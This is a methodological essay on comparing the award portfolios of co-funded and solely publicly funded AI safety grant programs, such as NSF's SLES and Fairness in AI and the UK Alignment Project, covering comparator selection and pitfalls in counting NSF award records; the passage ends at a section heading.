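# Comparing the Awards of Co-funded and Solely Publicly Funded AI Safety Programs

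## What is compared, and where a co-funder could affect the awards

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Governments fund part of it through calls for proposals, in which an agency describes the research it wants, researchers apply, experts review the applications, and the agency chooses which to fund. In some of these programs, a philanthropy or a company pays part of the cost. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) with money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and from Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with it. NSF also ran the Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence (FAI) with Amazon. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body called the AI Safety Institute until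 February 2025, set up the Alignment Project with a coalition that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants are funded only with public money.

Co-funded programs may support different topics, institutions and researchers from solely publicly funded programs. Finding such a difference would be easier than showing that co-funding caused it.

### Terms

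A *co-funder* is a philanthropy or company that covers part of the cost, in money or in kind, of a research program run by a government body. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) contributed cloud computing credits to the Alignment Project, worth up to £5 million according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation in the coalition. A company that separately supports one researcher's project is not a co-funder, because it covers none of the program's cost. A *co-funded program* has at least one government funder and at least one co-funder, and a *solely public program* has only government funders.

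A program funded by several government bodies still counts as solely public. This is debatable, since a second agency can attach conditions just as a company can. For example, CIFAR told applicants that the Canadian AI Safety Institute had contributed up to $1 million to the Alignment Project specifically for Canadian research. But the dispute is about private money in public programs, and treating every program with two agencies as co-funded would obscure that. If Canadians turn out to hold an unusual number of Alignment Project awards, a government's condition may explain it without any influence from a co-funder.

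An *award portfolio* is the distribution of all a program's awards over topics, institutions and researchers. Single awards reveal little, because almost any one of them could have been made with or without a co-funder. A difference between portfolios would be, for example, mathematical theory or a few rich universities taking a larger share in one program than in a similar one. The portfolios are small, so a handful of awards can change the shares considerably. According to Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon, announces latest Fairness in AI...*, FAI made 21 awards in its first two rounds and 13 in its third. NSF planned about nine SLES awards a year for two years. The Alignment Project funded 60 projects in its first round, and UK AISI told researchers in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026.

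### The objection to company money, and NSF's answer

The argument dates from the spring of 2019, after Amazon joined NSF that March in a $20 million program on fairness in AI. The Intercept (2019) later listed the program among corporate "ethical AI" efforts, alongside Microsoft's published principles, IBM's bias-checking toolkit and Facebook's $7.5 million for an ethics centre in Munich. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor and co-director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, objected to the program in a commentary in *Nature*. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reported his view that organisations working to make AI fair must be publicly funded, peer-reviewed and transparent to civil society. He called on society to demand more public money for independent research rather than count on companies to fill the gap "without corrupting the process".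 The Berkman Klein Center's *How Tech Companies Are Shaping the Rules Governing AI* (2019) quotes a similar remark he made to *Wired*, that government had to recover its purpose as a counterweight to industry power.

In an emailed reply, which AIwire printed in full, NSF said that Amazon paid part of the cost but would play no role in selecting proposals. The research would be fundamental and "pre-competitive", and its expected products were open-source tools and public datasets. Amazon's researchers might advise a project or host student interns, but only if the awardee requested or agreed to it. NSF also defended such partnerships in general, saying that they bring pressing real-world problems to university researchers and get results to market faster.

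NSF had a good answer to the charge that Amazon would pick the winners, but Benkler's worry was wider. A company could skew a field's research without reading any proposals. It might be enough that an agency opens a call on a subject the company cares about, and that researchers who distrust the company don't apply. NSF's general defence lends this some support, because if partnerships bring industry's problems to universities, they change what universities study (for the better, in NSF's view). Nobody could check any of this against awards at the time, because applicants had until the end of June 2019 to submit their proposals.

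### From call to award

A funding program has five steps: the funders write a call, researchers decide whether to apply, reviewers assess the applications, someone makes the final selection, and the funders publish a record of what they funded. A co-funder could affect any of these steps, and the evidence of its influence would differ from step to step.

A co-funder can probably influence the awards most through the *call scope*, meaning what the published call will and will not fund. Helping to set the scope affects every later step without favouring any particular applicant. In its 2023 call for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (SLES), NSF described the program as building on the joint goals of NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among undesirable system behaviours. Open Philanthropy filed its own grant for the program under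 potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. If a co-funder influences the scope, the funded topics should differ from those of a *comparator call*, a solely public call that resembles the co-funded one in everything but the co-funder. The same difference should already appear in the text of the call and in the applications. Even a clear difference would not prove that the co-funder caused it, since an agency may choose a partner that already shares its goals, and the phrase "joint goals" is equally consistent with that explanation.

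Calls also determine who may apply. NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking any part in SLES proposals, even as unfunded collaborators. It was less strict about Amazon in the third FAI call, which let people with Amazon ties take part if they held a primary appointment elsewhere, such as a professorship, and acted only in that capacity (NSF 2021). A professor who also consults for Amazon could therefore be an FAI awardee under that rule.

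Next, researchers decide whether to apply, and a co-funder's name and terms can affect that decision as much as its money. FAI awardees had to grant both NSF and Amazon a royalty-free licence to inventions from the project, and to release their code under a permissive open-source licence such as BSD or Apache. A researcher who shared Benkler's view might not have applied at all. The Alignment Project could instead attract applicants by also offering AWS credits for experiments beyond the usual academic budget, and venture capital for companies in exchange for equity. If co-funding changed who applied, the *applicant pool* (all eligible proposals, including the declined ones) would have an unusual mix of institutions or researchers, and the awards would have a similar mix because every group would succeed at about the same rate.

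Funders seldom publish much about the applicant pool. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project received a total of more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The British applicant pools probably overlap, because UK AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants to the first phase of its systemic safety grants to apply to the Alignment Project in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

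At the review step, a co-funder could suggest reviewers, add criteria or score applications itself. If this influenced the awards, applications closer to the co-funder's interests would succeed more often than equally good applications further from them. A list of awards cannot show whether this happened. If a program funds many projects on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model), its reviewers may have favoured the topic, or they may have received many good proposals on it.

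Final selection is a separate step because scores rarely decide everything. At NSF, reviewers advise, a program officer recommends, and a division director acts on the recommendation. A co-funder with a veto could leave some high-scoring proposals unfunded. A co-funder with an earmark would produce a cluster of awards that fit its condition, as the Canadian money might. Even without an earmark, the coalition's membership can affect selection. AISI told applicants that only certain funders would accept for-profit companies, so the number of companies among the awardees depends partly on which funders joined.

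Finally, the public record cannot alter the awards, but it can make them appear to differ when they don't. For SLES, Open Philanthropy's money passed through NSF. It recommended $5 million for NSF to regrant, equal to a quarter of the $20 million that NSF announced for the program. In FAI, each funder paid separately, NSF by grant and Amazon by its own contract or gift, so an NSF entry for an FAI project may show only part of the money. In 2021, NSF asked applicants for total budgets between $600,000 and $1 million, yet at least nine of the thirteen amounts that Amazon Science listed for that round are below the minimum, several at exactly $392,993. The listed amounts most likely leave out one funder's share. Comparing them with ordinary NSF grants would make FAI projects look smaller than they were.

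### What the co-funders may formally do

The co-funders' formal roles differ considerably between the three programs. NSF set out the roles for SLES and FAI in the calls. UK AISI described those for the Alignment Project in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and in the instructions on the project's website, *How to apply* (2025).

| | SLES | FAI (2021 call) | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
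| Co-funders | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | Amazon | Companies, philanthropies and venture capital funds |
| During review | Observe; have access to proposals, unattributed reviews and panel summaries | Does not take part, observe or receive proposals; gets summary counts | May review and score applications by their own criteria |
| Who decides | NSF | NSF | A selection board, after an independent panel's assessment |
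| After the award | Receive information from NSF's project reports | Pays awardees directly; may require its own reports, meetings and on-site reviews; does not receive NSF's project reports | May set their own terms in funding agreements |
| Set out by | NSF | NSF | UK AISI, UK AISI, UK AISI |

In the two American programs, the philanthropies were closer to the selection process than Amazon was. NSF gave Amazon only the number of proposals, the number of organisations that submitted them and the number of proposals in each rating category. After selecting the winners, NSF also gave Amazon their names, institutions and budgets so that Amazon could pay them. Amazon Science likewise stated that the company does not participate in selection. Amazon has an interest in saying so, but NSF's rule is specific enough that any breach would be clear. If Amazon influenced the FAI portfolio, it more likely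 did so through the call for proposals or the applicant pool.

Amazon had more contact with the awardees once the projects had begun. In its 2019 reply to Benkler, NSF stressed that Amazon's researchers would join a project only with the awardee's consent. The 2021 call had the same rule and added that these researchers would not attempt to direct the research. It also let Amazon require progress reports and on-site reviews, but instructed awardees not to share anything confidential. This contact might affect how a funded project develops, but it comes too late to affect who wins an award, unless some researchers expected it and chose not to apply.

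For SLES, NSF wrote that the co-funders would "only observe" the review. That rules out scoring and voting, but a program officer could still learn in ordinary conversation what the co-funders, who paid for much of the program, hoped to see. SLES also had two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, so the co-funders could have watched the first round and made their views known before the second. There is no evidence that they did. The formal rules make direct influence on selection unlikely in SLES, but they exclude less than the FAI rules do.

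The Alignment Project gave its co-funders the most explicit role in selection. AISI wrote in its guidance that "each funder" in the coalition may review and score applications by its own criteria, but in its answers to applicants' questions it wrote that "certain funders" may apply additional scoring. AISI's account of the finished round mentions expert reviewers and a moderation board, but not whether any co-funder used its right to score.

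In the first stage, AISI's research sponsors, the staff experts it assigns to projects, reviewed short expressions of interest for quality. According to UK AISI, 101 of the 800-odd applications, about one in eight, reached the second stage, and 60 of those won funding. The guidance places the funders' scoring in the second stage. If events followed the guidance, co-funders' scores could have influenced which 60 of the 101 got money, but most applications had already been rejected by then. Co-funders could still have influenced the shortlist indirectly, because AISI had told applicants that it would shortlist by the likelihood of funding success, and staff who judge that likelihood may well think about what the funders want.

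Co-funders in the coalition also did not all have the same opportunity to affect the awards. OpenAI, which joined after the launch, stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of already-vetted projects that the fund could support. Guiding the direction of the research was a separate task, which UK AISI gave to a group of expert advisers, most of them professors.

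### Whether anyone has made the comparison

A search in October 2026 found no published comparison of the awards of co-funded and solely public AI safety programs. The funders have published calls, announcements and lists of awardees for their own programs, which are enough to begin a comparison. The FAI list from Amazon Science, for example, gives project descriptions, investigators, institutions and amounts, and AISI has published a full list of its 60 awardees. The declined proposals and their scores would bear most directly on the dispute over selection. NSF holds this information for its two programs, and the SLES co-funders had access to some of it, but NSF treats reviews as confidential.

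## Choosing a publicly funded call that is truly comparable

The ideal comparator for SLES would be the same call, issued by NSF in the same year without money from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF never issued such a call, so an analyst must use a real public one. Any difference between that call and SLES besides the source of funding could also explain a difference between their awards.

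### What the two calls should share

Seven features matter most: agency, year, scope, award size, duration, eligibility and review method. Each agency has its own staff, reviewers and regular applicants, so two agencies would probably fund different people even if they issued identical calls. The year matters because AI research changes quickly. Few academics proposed work on chatbots before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, regardless of the funder. Award size and duration limit what a project can attempt, and eligibility rules limit who can win. The review method matters because a panel of outside academics and an agency's own staff may well prefer different proposals.

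An analyst can correct some mismatches between calls by dropping awards. If only one program funds companies, the comparison can exclude awards to companies, and it can also exclude awards whose size or topic only one call allowed. Dropping awards can't correct for a difference in agency, year or review method, because that difference affects every award. With portfolios this small, a few exclusions could also leave too few awards to distinguish a pattern from chance.

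The analyst should choose the comparator from the calls alone, before looking at the awards. SLES has more than one defensible comparator, and an analyst who had already seen the awards could pick the one that gave the answer they expected.

### NSF calls close to SLES

NSF's *Formal Methods in the Field* (FMitF) is the closest publicly funded match to SLES. Formal methods use logic and mathematics to specify how a system should behave and to prove that it does. FMitF funds specialists in these methods to work with researchers in other areas of computing, including machine learning. The call with a February 2023 deadline came from the same three NSF divisions as SLES and shared two of its four program officers. It names no co-funder. NSF planned to spend $10 million on it, the same as the yearly budget for SLES. Its deadline was about three months before the first SLES deadline, and the next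 FMitF deadline, in February 2024, was five weeks after the second SLES deadline.

Even some of the wording is the same. Both call for general theories, principles and methodologies "that go beyond specific problem instances", and in both, an ideal proposal will argue "the potential for lasting impact" on two fronts. NSF's staff very likely used FMitF as a template for SLES, but the SLES passages on inspecting a model's internal logic, on "unknown unknowns" and on systems that competently pursue the wrong objective have no counterpart in the FMitF call. If the co-funders influenced the scope, they most likely did so in those passages, although NSF's own officers could also have written them.

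FMitF awards are similar in size to the smaller SLES awards. NSF divided SLES into Foundation projects, worth up to $800,000 over three years, and Synergy projects, worth $800,001 to $1.5 million over four. FMitF's main research track paid up to $750,000 over four years in 2023, which makes it a good match for the Foundation projects. NSF's 2024 call, *Formal Methods in the Field*, raised the limit to $1 million, so only the smallest Synergy projects have a counterpart. The comparison should leave out FMitF's smaller grants for turning research prototypes into usable tools and, from 2024, for teaching materials, because SLES had no equivalent. That leaves about 12 FMitF awards planned for 2023 and 9 for 2024.

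Eligibility is a bigger problem. Both programs were open to US universities and non-profit research organisations. But FMitF, unlike SLES, required every research team to include an expert in formal methods and one in another area of computing, and required investigators to hold a faculty post or a full-time research or teaching job. FMitF will therefore have more formal-methods specialists among its awardees regardless of what Open Philanthropy wanted, so that difference would not be evidence about the effects of co-funding.

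Many FMitF projects also have nothing to do with AI. The analyst could keep only those on systems that learn from data, since every SLES project had to involve such a system. Keeping only those on AI safety would be a mistake, because the comparison should measure, among other things, the share of awards that go to particular safety topics. Even keeping every project on learning systems may leave only a handful of awards a year.

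Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) could provide more. It funds research on systems that combine computing with physical equipment, in areas such as transport, energy and healthcare. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NSF offers $32M for agency-specific research on cyber-physical systems* lists machine learning, autonomy, security and verification among the field's foundations, and NSF named cyber-physical systems as an application area for SLES. NSF's partners in the 2024 call, *Cyber Physical Systems*, are the Departments of Homeland Security, Transportation and Agriculture, so the program is solely publicly funded, though each department may favour research that suits its own mission.

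CPS's Medium projects overlap in award size with both kinds of SLES project. The University of Akron's *Cyber-Physical Systems* reproduces an earlier call that offered them $500,001 to $1.2 million for up to three years. GrantExec, a grants listing service, gives the same upper limit and duration for the 2024 call, so both probably applied in 2023 as well. Small projects could receive at most $500,000 until the 2024 revision raised the limit to $600,000, according to Granted AI's *Cyber Physical Systems*. Frontier projects, the largest class, could receive up to $7 million in 2024, far more than any SLES project could.

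Timing is harder to match. NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems* (CPS), the call in force in 2023, allowed researchers to submit Small and Medium proposals at any time. The analyst would have to choose CPS awards by start date, and some of their proposals might be considerably older than the SLES ones.

The two comparators can be combined by matching FMitF's research awards with the Foundation projects and CPS's Medium awards with the Synergy projects, for which NSF required experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. It also helps to compare SLES with each program separately, because FMitF leans towards mathematics and CPS towards engineering. If SLES differs from both in the same way, the difference is unlikely to be due to the peculiarities of one comparator.

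Two other NSF programs are unsuitable because of their scope. Robust Intelligence funds AI research in general, and most of its awards would have been ineligible for SLES, which excluded proposals that did not focus on safety or would improve it mainly as a by-product of better accuracy. Comparing Robust Intelligence with SLES would mostly show that a safety program funds more safety research. Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) is NSF's cybersecurity program, and NSF excluded cybersecurity from SLES.

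### Topics that are missing because NSF excluded them

The SLES call states that "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope", so a lack of SLES awards for defending models against hackers would not be evidence that the co-funders or reviewers disliked the topic. Statisticians call a category that is empty because of the rules a *structural zero*. An ordinary zero means researchers could have won money for the topic but didn't.

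Structural zeros also distort the shares of other topics. Suppose a comparator made 20 awards, including 5 on security and 5 on interpretability, and SLES made 18, including 6 on interpretability. Interpretability's share would be 25 percent in the comparator and 33 percent in SLES. But if the analyst drops the security awards, the comparator's share rises to 5 out of 15, which is also 33 percent.

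Dropping an excluded topic from the comparison could hide a co-funder's influence if the co-funder had asked for the exclusion. That seems unlikely here, since NSF had already excluded work on "specific vulnerabilities or attacks" from FMitF, a program with no co-funder. The FMitF exclusion is narrower, because it allows security work as part of a broader effort to make systems correct and reliable. But NSF also has an ordinary reason to keep security out of a new program, since SaTC already funds it. The analyst should still calculate the shares twice, once with every topic to show how the whole programs differ, including in scope, and once with only the topics both calls allowed to show whether they differ in anything besides scope.

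The exclusion is hard to apply to some projects. NSF counted robustness as a form of safety, and researchers often test robustness by searching for the inputs that make a model fail worst. A project that does this to prepare a self-driving car for unusual weather would be eligible, but one that does it to stop an attacker might not be. An analyst who drops every award that mentions adversarial inputs would probably remove some that SLES could have funded.

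The SLES call might have increased the number of interpretability awards. NSF wrote that safety may, "in some instances", require new methods for inspecting and interpreting the internal logic of learned models. This made interpretability an obvious but optional topic for applicants. FMitF neither asked for it nor ruled it out. If SLES funded more interpretability work than FMitF, the first explanation to consider is that researchers were responding to the call.

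Another part of the SLES call made some interpretability research harder to propose. Every proposal needed a plan for showing that a system meets a stated safety property, and NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a safety plan or a validation section. Researchers who wanted to explore a language model's internals without knowing what they would find might have struggled to write either. SLES could therefore include less exploratory interpretability work than the call's wording suggests, even if everyone involved wanted more.

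### A comparator for Fairness in AI

FAI has no obvious solely publicly funded counterpart. The best option is probably a set of NSF awards on fairness in AI made in the same years without Amazon's money, through programs such as Robust Intelligence. NSF told FAI applicants to begin their project titles with "FAI", so an analyst can easily tell the two groups apart.

The ordinary awards would have to meet FAI's conditions. For the third round, NSF wanted a lead investigator with expertise in computer science, a project of up to three years and a total budget of $600,000 to $1 million. That budget range was new in 2021, so the analyst needs a different one for the first two rounds. The analyst should match awards on total budget rather than on the listed amounts, which probably leave out one funder's share.

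Some differences would remain even after careful matching. FAI projects had to put their innovations into real systems, and reviewers judged proposals partly on how well they would do so. NSF's two standard criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, include no such requirement, so FAI awards should be more applied than ordinary ones. The call also listed speech, language, computer vision and logistics among the possible application areas, all of which matter to Amazon's business. If these areas were unusually common in FAI, the wording of the call alone might explain it. Comparing awards can't establish whether Amazon suggested that wording.

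NSF also advised researchers that proposals centred on differential privacy would fit SaTC better. Differential privacy is a mathematical method for learning from a dataset while revealing very little about any one person in it. The advice was not binding, but it probably sent some projects elsewhere, so the analyst should also run the comparison without awards centred on differential privacy.

The analyst would pick the ordinary awards for being about fairness, so the comparison could show whether the two groups of awards supported different kinds of fairness research, but not whether Amazon's money led NSF to fund more of it overall. FAI may also have changed which projects ended up in the ordinary group. In 2021, a researcher with a strong fairness proposal could send it to FAI, a dedicated program. Those who applied elsewhere may have done so because their work didn't fit FAI, or because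 they objected to Amazon.

### Comparators for the Alignment Project

AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants differ greatly in scope from the Alignment Project, although they look like its natural public counterpart. The grants were for systemic safety, which protects societies and their infrastructure from the risks of AI. The FAQ for AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* distinguishes this from model safety, which makes the models themselves safer. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* suggested topics such as misinformation, critical infrastructure and changes in the labour market.

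The Alignment Project instead funds work on misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. Most projects that suit one program would be off topic in the other. If the systemic grants included more social science and the Alignment Project more computer science, that would show only that AISI had written calls on different topics.

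The eligibility rules and review processes also differ. Researchers anywhere in the world could lead an Alignment Project proposal, including those in start-ups and independent teams. A systemic grant needed a UK-based lead with an eligible employer, and at most 30 percent of the money could go to international partners. AISI also wanted to fund groups it had "little awareness" of, which might spread the awards over more institutions. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the peer review for AISI, with the option of choosing part of the shortlist at random. In the Alignment Project, AISI's staff did the first sift.

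AISI's Challenge Fund is a closer match. According to AISI's *Grants*, the fund opened on 5 March 2025, less than five months before the Alignment Project, and accepted applications from universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then developed a full proposal with an AISI research sponsor, as those shortlisted for the Alignment Project later did. Both programs normally paid monthly in arrears, after researchers reported on their milestones.

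The two programs' scopes overlap only in part. AISI emphasised cyber-attacks, misuse of AI, attempts to bypass safeguards and failures in areas such as finance and healthcare. But it also welcomed other topics relevant to the safe and secure development of AI, so researchers could have proposed alignment work. If the Challenge Fund made few alignment awards, the likely reason would be that AISI asked for such work less directly, or that some alignment researchers waited for the larger program.

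Challenge Fund awards ranged from £50,000 to £200,000. The Alignment Project's range is usually given as £50,000 to £1 million, but UK AISI set no limits in its application instructions and offered each project its own package of cash, computing credits and expert support. An analyst could improve the match by dropping Alignment Project awards above £200,000 and those to companies and independent teams. This would remove some awards that co-funders made possible, since only certain funders accepted for-profit companies. The narrower comparison would therefore help show whether similar applicants fared differently, but not everything the extra money changed.

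The Challenge Fund appears to have had no co-funder. AISI describes it as its own fund and mentions no contribution from a philanthropy or company. A small uncertainty remains because AISI offered some projects computing resources without naming the supplier. If a company donated them, it would count as an in-kind co-funder, so an analyst should check the grant agreements before treating the fund as solely public.

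### AI Forge

AI Forge, a new American program, might seem to offer a public comparator with a more current scope. NSF developed it with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, in collaboration with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NSF's *AI Forge* lists its subjects as interpretability, AI control (keeping a system within set limits even if it misbehaves) and adversarial robustness. For the second cycle, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* adds AI assurance, which includes checking scientific results that exceed human expertise.

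It is unclear whether AI Forge is solely publicly funded. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the program's online portal, lists only government bodies as sponsors. But DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a forum of industry, university and government participants that will "identify, fund, and manage" the research, so companies may pay for some of it. Universities must also estimate the computing or AI model credits they need and leave cloud costs out of their main budget. If AI companies donate those credits, AI Forge is co-funded under the definition used here.

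Companies have already influenced the scope of AI Forge. According to DARPA, eight leading AI companies and more than fifteen government chief AI officers took part in a workshop that defined the research challenges. Even if public money covers every cost, AI Forge cannot serve as an example of a program without industry involvement. It could be useful for a narrower comparison between programs where companies only advise on the scope and programs where they also pay.

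AI Forge's rules differ from those of SLES. GovSignals puts the first cycle's budget limit at $1.5 million, the same as for a Synergy project, but the money covers only 12 months. Lead investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents. Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, while SLES had no limit per institution, so a comparison of institutional concentration would partly measure this difference in rules. A governing council selects projects after teams present at a pitch day, whereas NSF used written peer review for SLES.

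The awards cannot be compared yet. The first application cycle has closed, but the program's portal still showed no active projects in October 2026. Future calls should come about every six months.

### How well each pair matches

In the table, "close" means the mismatch is probably too small to matter, "partial" means an analyst can reduce or allow for it, and "poor" means it could explain a large difference on its own. "Selectable" means the analyst can choose individual awards to fit. A dash means the scope has already ruled out the comparator. The CPS eligibility rating assumes the institutional rules that SLES, FMitF and FAI share.

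| Co-funded program and comparator | Agency | Year | Scope | Award size | Duration | Eligibility | Review method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLES and FMitF research track | Close | Close | Partial | Close for Foundation, poor for most Synergy | Close | Partial | Close |
| SLES and CPS Small and Medium | Close | Partial | Partial | Partial | Close | Probably close | Close |
| SLES and Robust Intelligence | Close | – | Poor | – | – | – | – |
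| SLES and SaTC | Close | – | Poor | – | – | – | – |
| SLES and AI Forge | Partial | Poor | Partial | Partial | Poor | Partial | Poor |
| FAI and ordinary NSF fairness awards | Close | Selectable | Partial | Selectable | Selectable | Selectable | Partial |
| Alignment Project and Systemic AI Safety Grants | Close | Partial | Poor | Partial | Unclear | Poor | Poor |
| Alignment Project and Challenge Fund | Close | Close | Partial | Partial | Unclear | Partial | Close, apart from co-funders' right to score |

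## Assembling the award records and avoiding false counts

After choosing a comparator, an analyst needs to list what each program funded. NSF publishes the American programs' awards in a free online database with one entry per award, but a single project can hold several awards. The 11 projects NSF announced from the first SLES round may take up as many as 18 entries. An analyst who mistook entries for projects would get the program's size, average award and mix of topics wrong.

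### What the public records contain

NSF's database goes back to 1989, according to NSF's *Award Search Overview*, so it covers every program discussed here. An analyst can search it by hand or through its API, an interface that lets a script request records in bulk. These are the most useful fields:

| Field in the API | Contents | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| title | Project title, with any program prefix | Another label can come before the prefix |
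| awardeeName | Institution that holds the award | Omits partners that the holder pays from its own award |
| pdPIName, coPDPI | Lead investigator and co-investigators | Same person may appear under different forms of a name |
| fundProgramName | NSF program behind the award | May not match the name of the call |
| estimatedTotalAmt | Total that NSF expects to pay | May omit a co-funder's share |
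| fundsObligatedAmt | Money NSF has committed so far | Too low for grants that NSF funds in instalments |
| startDate, expDate | Start and end dates | Early termination changes the end date |
| abstractText | Public description of the project | Linked awards can repeat the same text |

A script has to request most of these fields by name. According to NSF's instructions, the API by default returns the title, institution, lead investigator and money committed so far, but not the abstract or the expected total. It also returns at most 25 records at a time, so a script that doesn't request the next page will miss the rest. SLES probably has more than 25 records across its two rounds.

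No field in the NSF award records identifies a co-funder. The closest is primaryProgram, which gives the fund that NSF paid from. If NSF kept the philanthropies' money in a separate account for donations, this field might show which SLES awards drew on it.

NSF's entries also change over time. A document from the US General Services Administration (GSA) describes a daily job that updates the award files. The same search may therefore return different results a year later, so an analyst should save a dated copy of each download.

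UK AISI's records are less uniform. It has published a list of the 60 Alignment Project awardees, but its announcement describes only three projects in detail and gives no amounts for them. Dividing the program's £27 million by 60 would not give a reliable average award, because the £27 million is the total funding available, and some of it may be computing credits or may be unspent. Gateway to Research, the public database of UK Research and Innovation, covers grants from the research councils and Innovate UK. It may include some Systemic AI Safety Grants, since two of those bodies helped run that program, but an analyst shouldn't assume that it includes AISI's other awards.

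### Finding every SLES award

NSF told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES:". Searching for titles that start this way would miss collaborative projects, whose titles have another label in front. For example, the full title of *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* begins "Collaborative Research: SLES:". It is safer to search for "SLES" anywhere in the title and limit the results to awards from 2023 onwards. Some irrelevant awards may still turn up, since SLES also stands for a common detergent.

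A second search should look for mentions of the partnership in award abstracts. The same project's abstract describes the research as "supported by a partnership between the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy". It doesn't mention Good Ventures, so a search that required both partners' names would miss it. This search needs no programming, because the free-text search on NSF's website covers abstracts as well as titles, according to the University of North Carolina's guide *NSF Award Search*. The wording may vary between awards, so an analyst should run both searches and compare the results with the list of funded projects that NSF links from its archived SLES page. The analyst should then check any award that appears in only one of the three.

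For the first deadline, NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, slightly more than the nine projects and $10 million it had planned. A search in October 2026 found no published total for the second deadline. If NSF kept to its overall budget of $20 million, about $9 million remained, enough for roughly nine more projects of the same average size. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, an abstract on the CPS-VO website for cyber-physical systems researchers, describes an SLES project that is not among the first 11, so the project presumably comes from the second round. SLES therefore funded at least 12 projects and probably about 20.

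### One project, several awards

Universities applying to NSF together can submit one proposal, with the lead university paying its partners, or separate linked proposals. The first route leads to one award and the second to an award for each university, even if the research is identical.

The safety-assessment project took the second route. Xiang's (2025) slides of the same title list grant 2331937 for the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, which leads the project, and grant 2331938 for Xiang's own institution, Augusta University. A simple count of grant numbers would treat this one project as two.

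Six of the 11 first-round projects involve more than one institution. If every institution has its own award, the 11 projects have 18 entries. The average project is worth about $990,000, but the average entry would be about $606,000. Counting each entry as a project would therefore make the average SLES project appear to fall under the $750,000 limit for FMitF's main research track in 2023, when it is well above it. It would also put some projects in the wrong size class. For example, two linked $600,000 awards for one $1.2 million Synergy project would look like two Foundation projects.

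The mix of topics would change too. The University of Michigan, Arizona State University and Ohio State University share a project on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Its three awards would make up 17 percent of the entries, though it is 9 percent of the projects.

To avoid these errors, the analyst should remove labels such as "Collaborative Research" from the titles, group the entries whose remaining titles match, and check that their abstracts match too. The analyst should then count each group as one project, add its amounts together, and keep all its institutions for measuring concentration. The same steps should be applied to the comparator. They are especially important for FMitF, because its teams must combine two kinds of expertise and so may often span two universities.

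Press announcements are not a reliable substitute for award records. NSF's announcements named up to three institutions for each SLES project, but only one university for each of the 13 FAI projects of 2022. FAI's researchers may have collaborated less, or NSF may have named only the lead university.

### Transfers and supplements

A project can also appear twice in the records when its investigator moves to another university. NSF may end the original award and issue a new one to the new university, even though it selected the project only once. For this reason, *Methods for Funding Curves*, by Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks terminated research grants, excludes transfers from its counts of NSF awards.

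Award 2612141 is probably a transfer. FindGrants, a grants listing service, lists it at up to $400,000 with a date of 31 July 2027. Its abstract matches that of the Nebraska and Augusta project, including the partnership sentence. But NSF award numbers normally begin with the fiscal year of the application, so this number suggests a 2026 application, about two years after the last SLES deadline. The project's lead investigator also seems to have moved. Xiang names him as Hoang-Dung Tran of Nebraska, while OpenGrants, another listing service, lists a different award under a Dung Tran at the University of Florida.

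None of this proves that 2612141 is Tran's transferred award, since FindGrants lists neither an investigator nor an institution for it. NSF's entry should list both, and an analyst should check it before excluding the award. If it is a transfer, the analyst should keep the original institutions and drop the later entry. Counting all three entries separately would count one project three times, and could add Florida to the institutions that SLES selected, although the reviewers assessed a team from Nebraska and Augusta. Adding up the amounts could also count the unspent money twice if the old entry still shows the full original award.

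Grant Witness treats an award as a transfer if NSF first committed money to it in a fiscal year that ended before the award's start date. This rule might misclassify some ordinary awards, because the federal fiscal year ends on 30 September and NSF could commit money that month to a project starting in October. An older entry with the same abstract is better evidence of a transfer.

Transfers can bias the comparison even when both programs have the same number of them. A search for the partnership sentence finds SLES transfers from any year, while a search for comparator awards that started in 2023 or 2024 misses later transfers. The analyst should remove transfers from both groups.

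Supplements, which add money to a project already under way, are less likely to cause false counts at NSF. According to Grant Witness, an NSF grant typically has a single federal award number, whereas the National Institutes of Health tracks supplements separately. An NSF supplement should therefore usually increase the amount in an existing entry rather than add a new one. Supplements still affect comparisons of award amounts, because the extra funds may have arrived long after the reviewers chose the project.

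Grants that NSF funds in instalments have the opposite problem. Newer grants have less money committed so far because NSF has had less time to add to them. Grant Witness treats the expected total as the better measure for these grants. NSF planned to make SLES awards as standard grants, so this problem is more likely to affect the comparators.

### Amounts that leave out a co-funder

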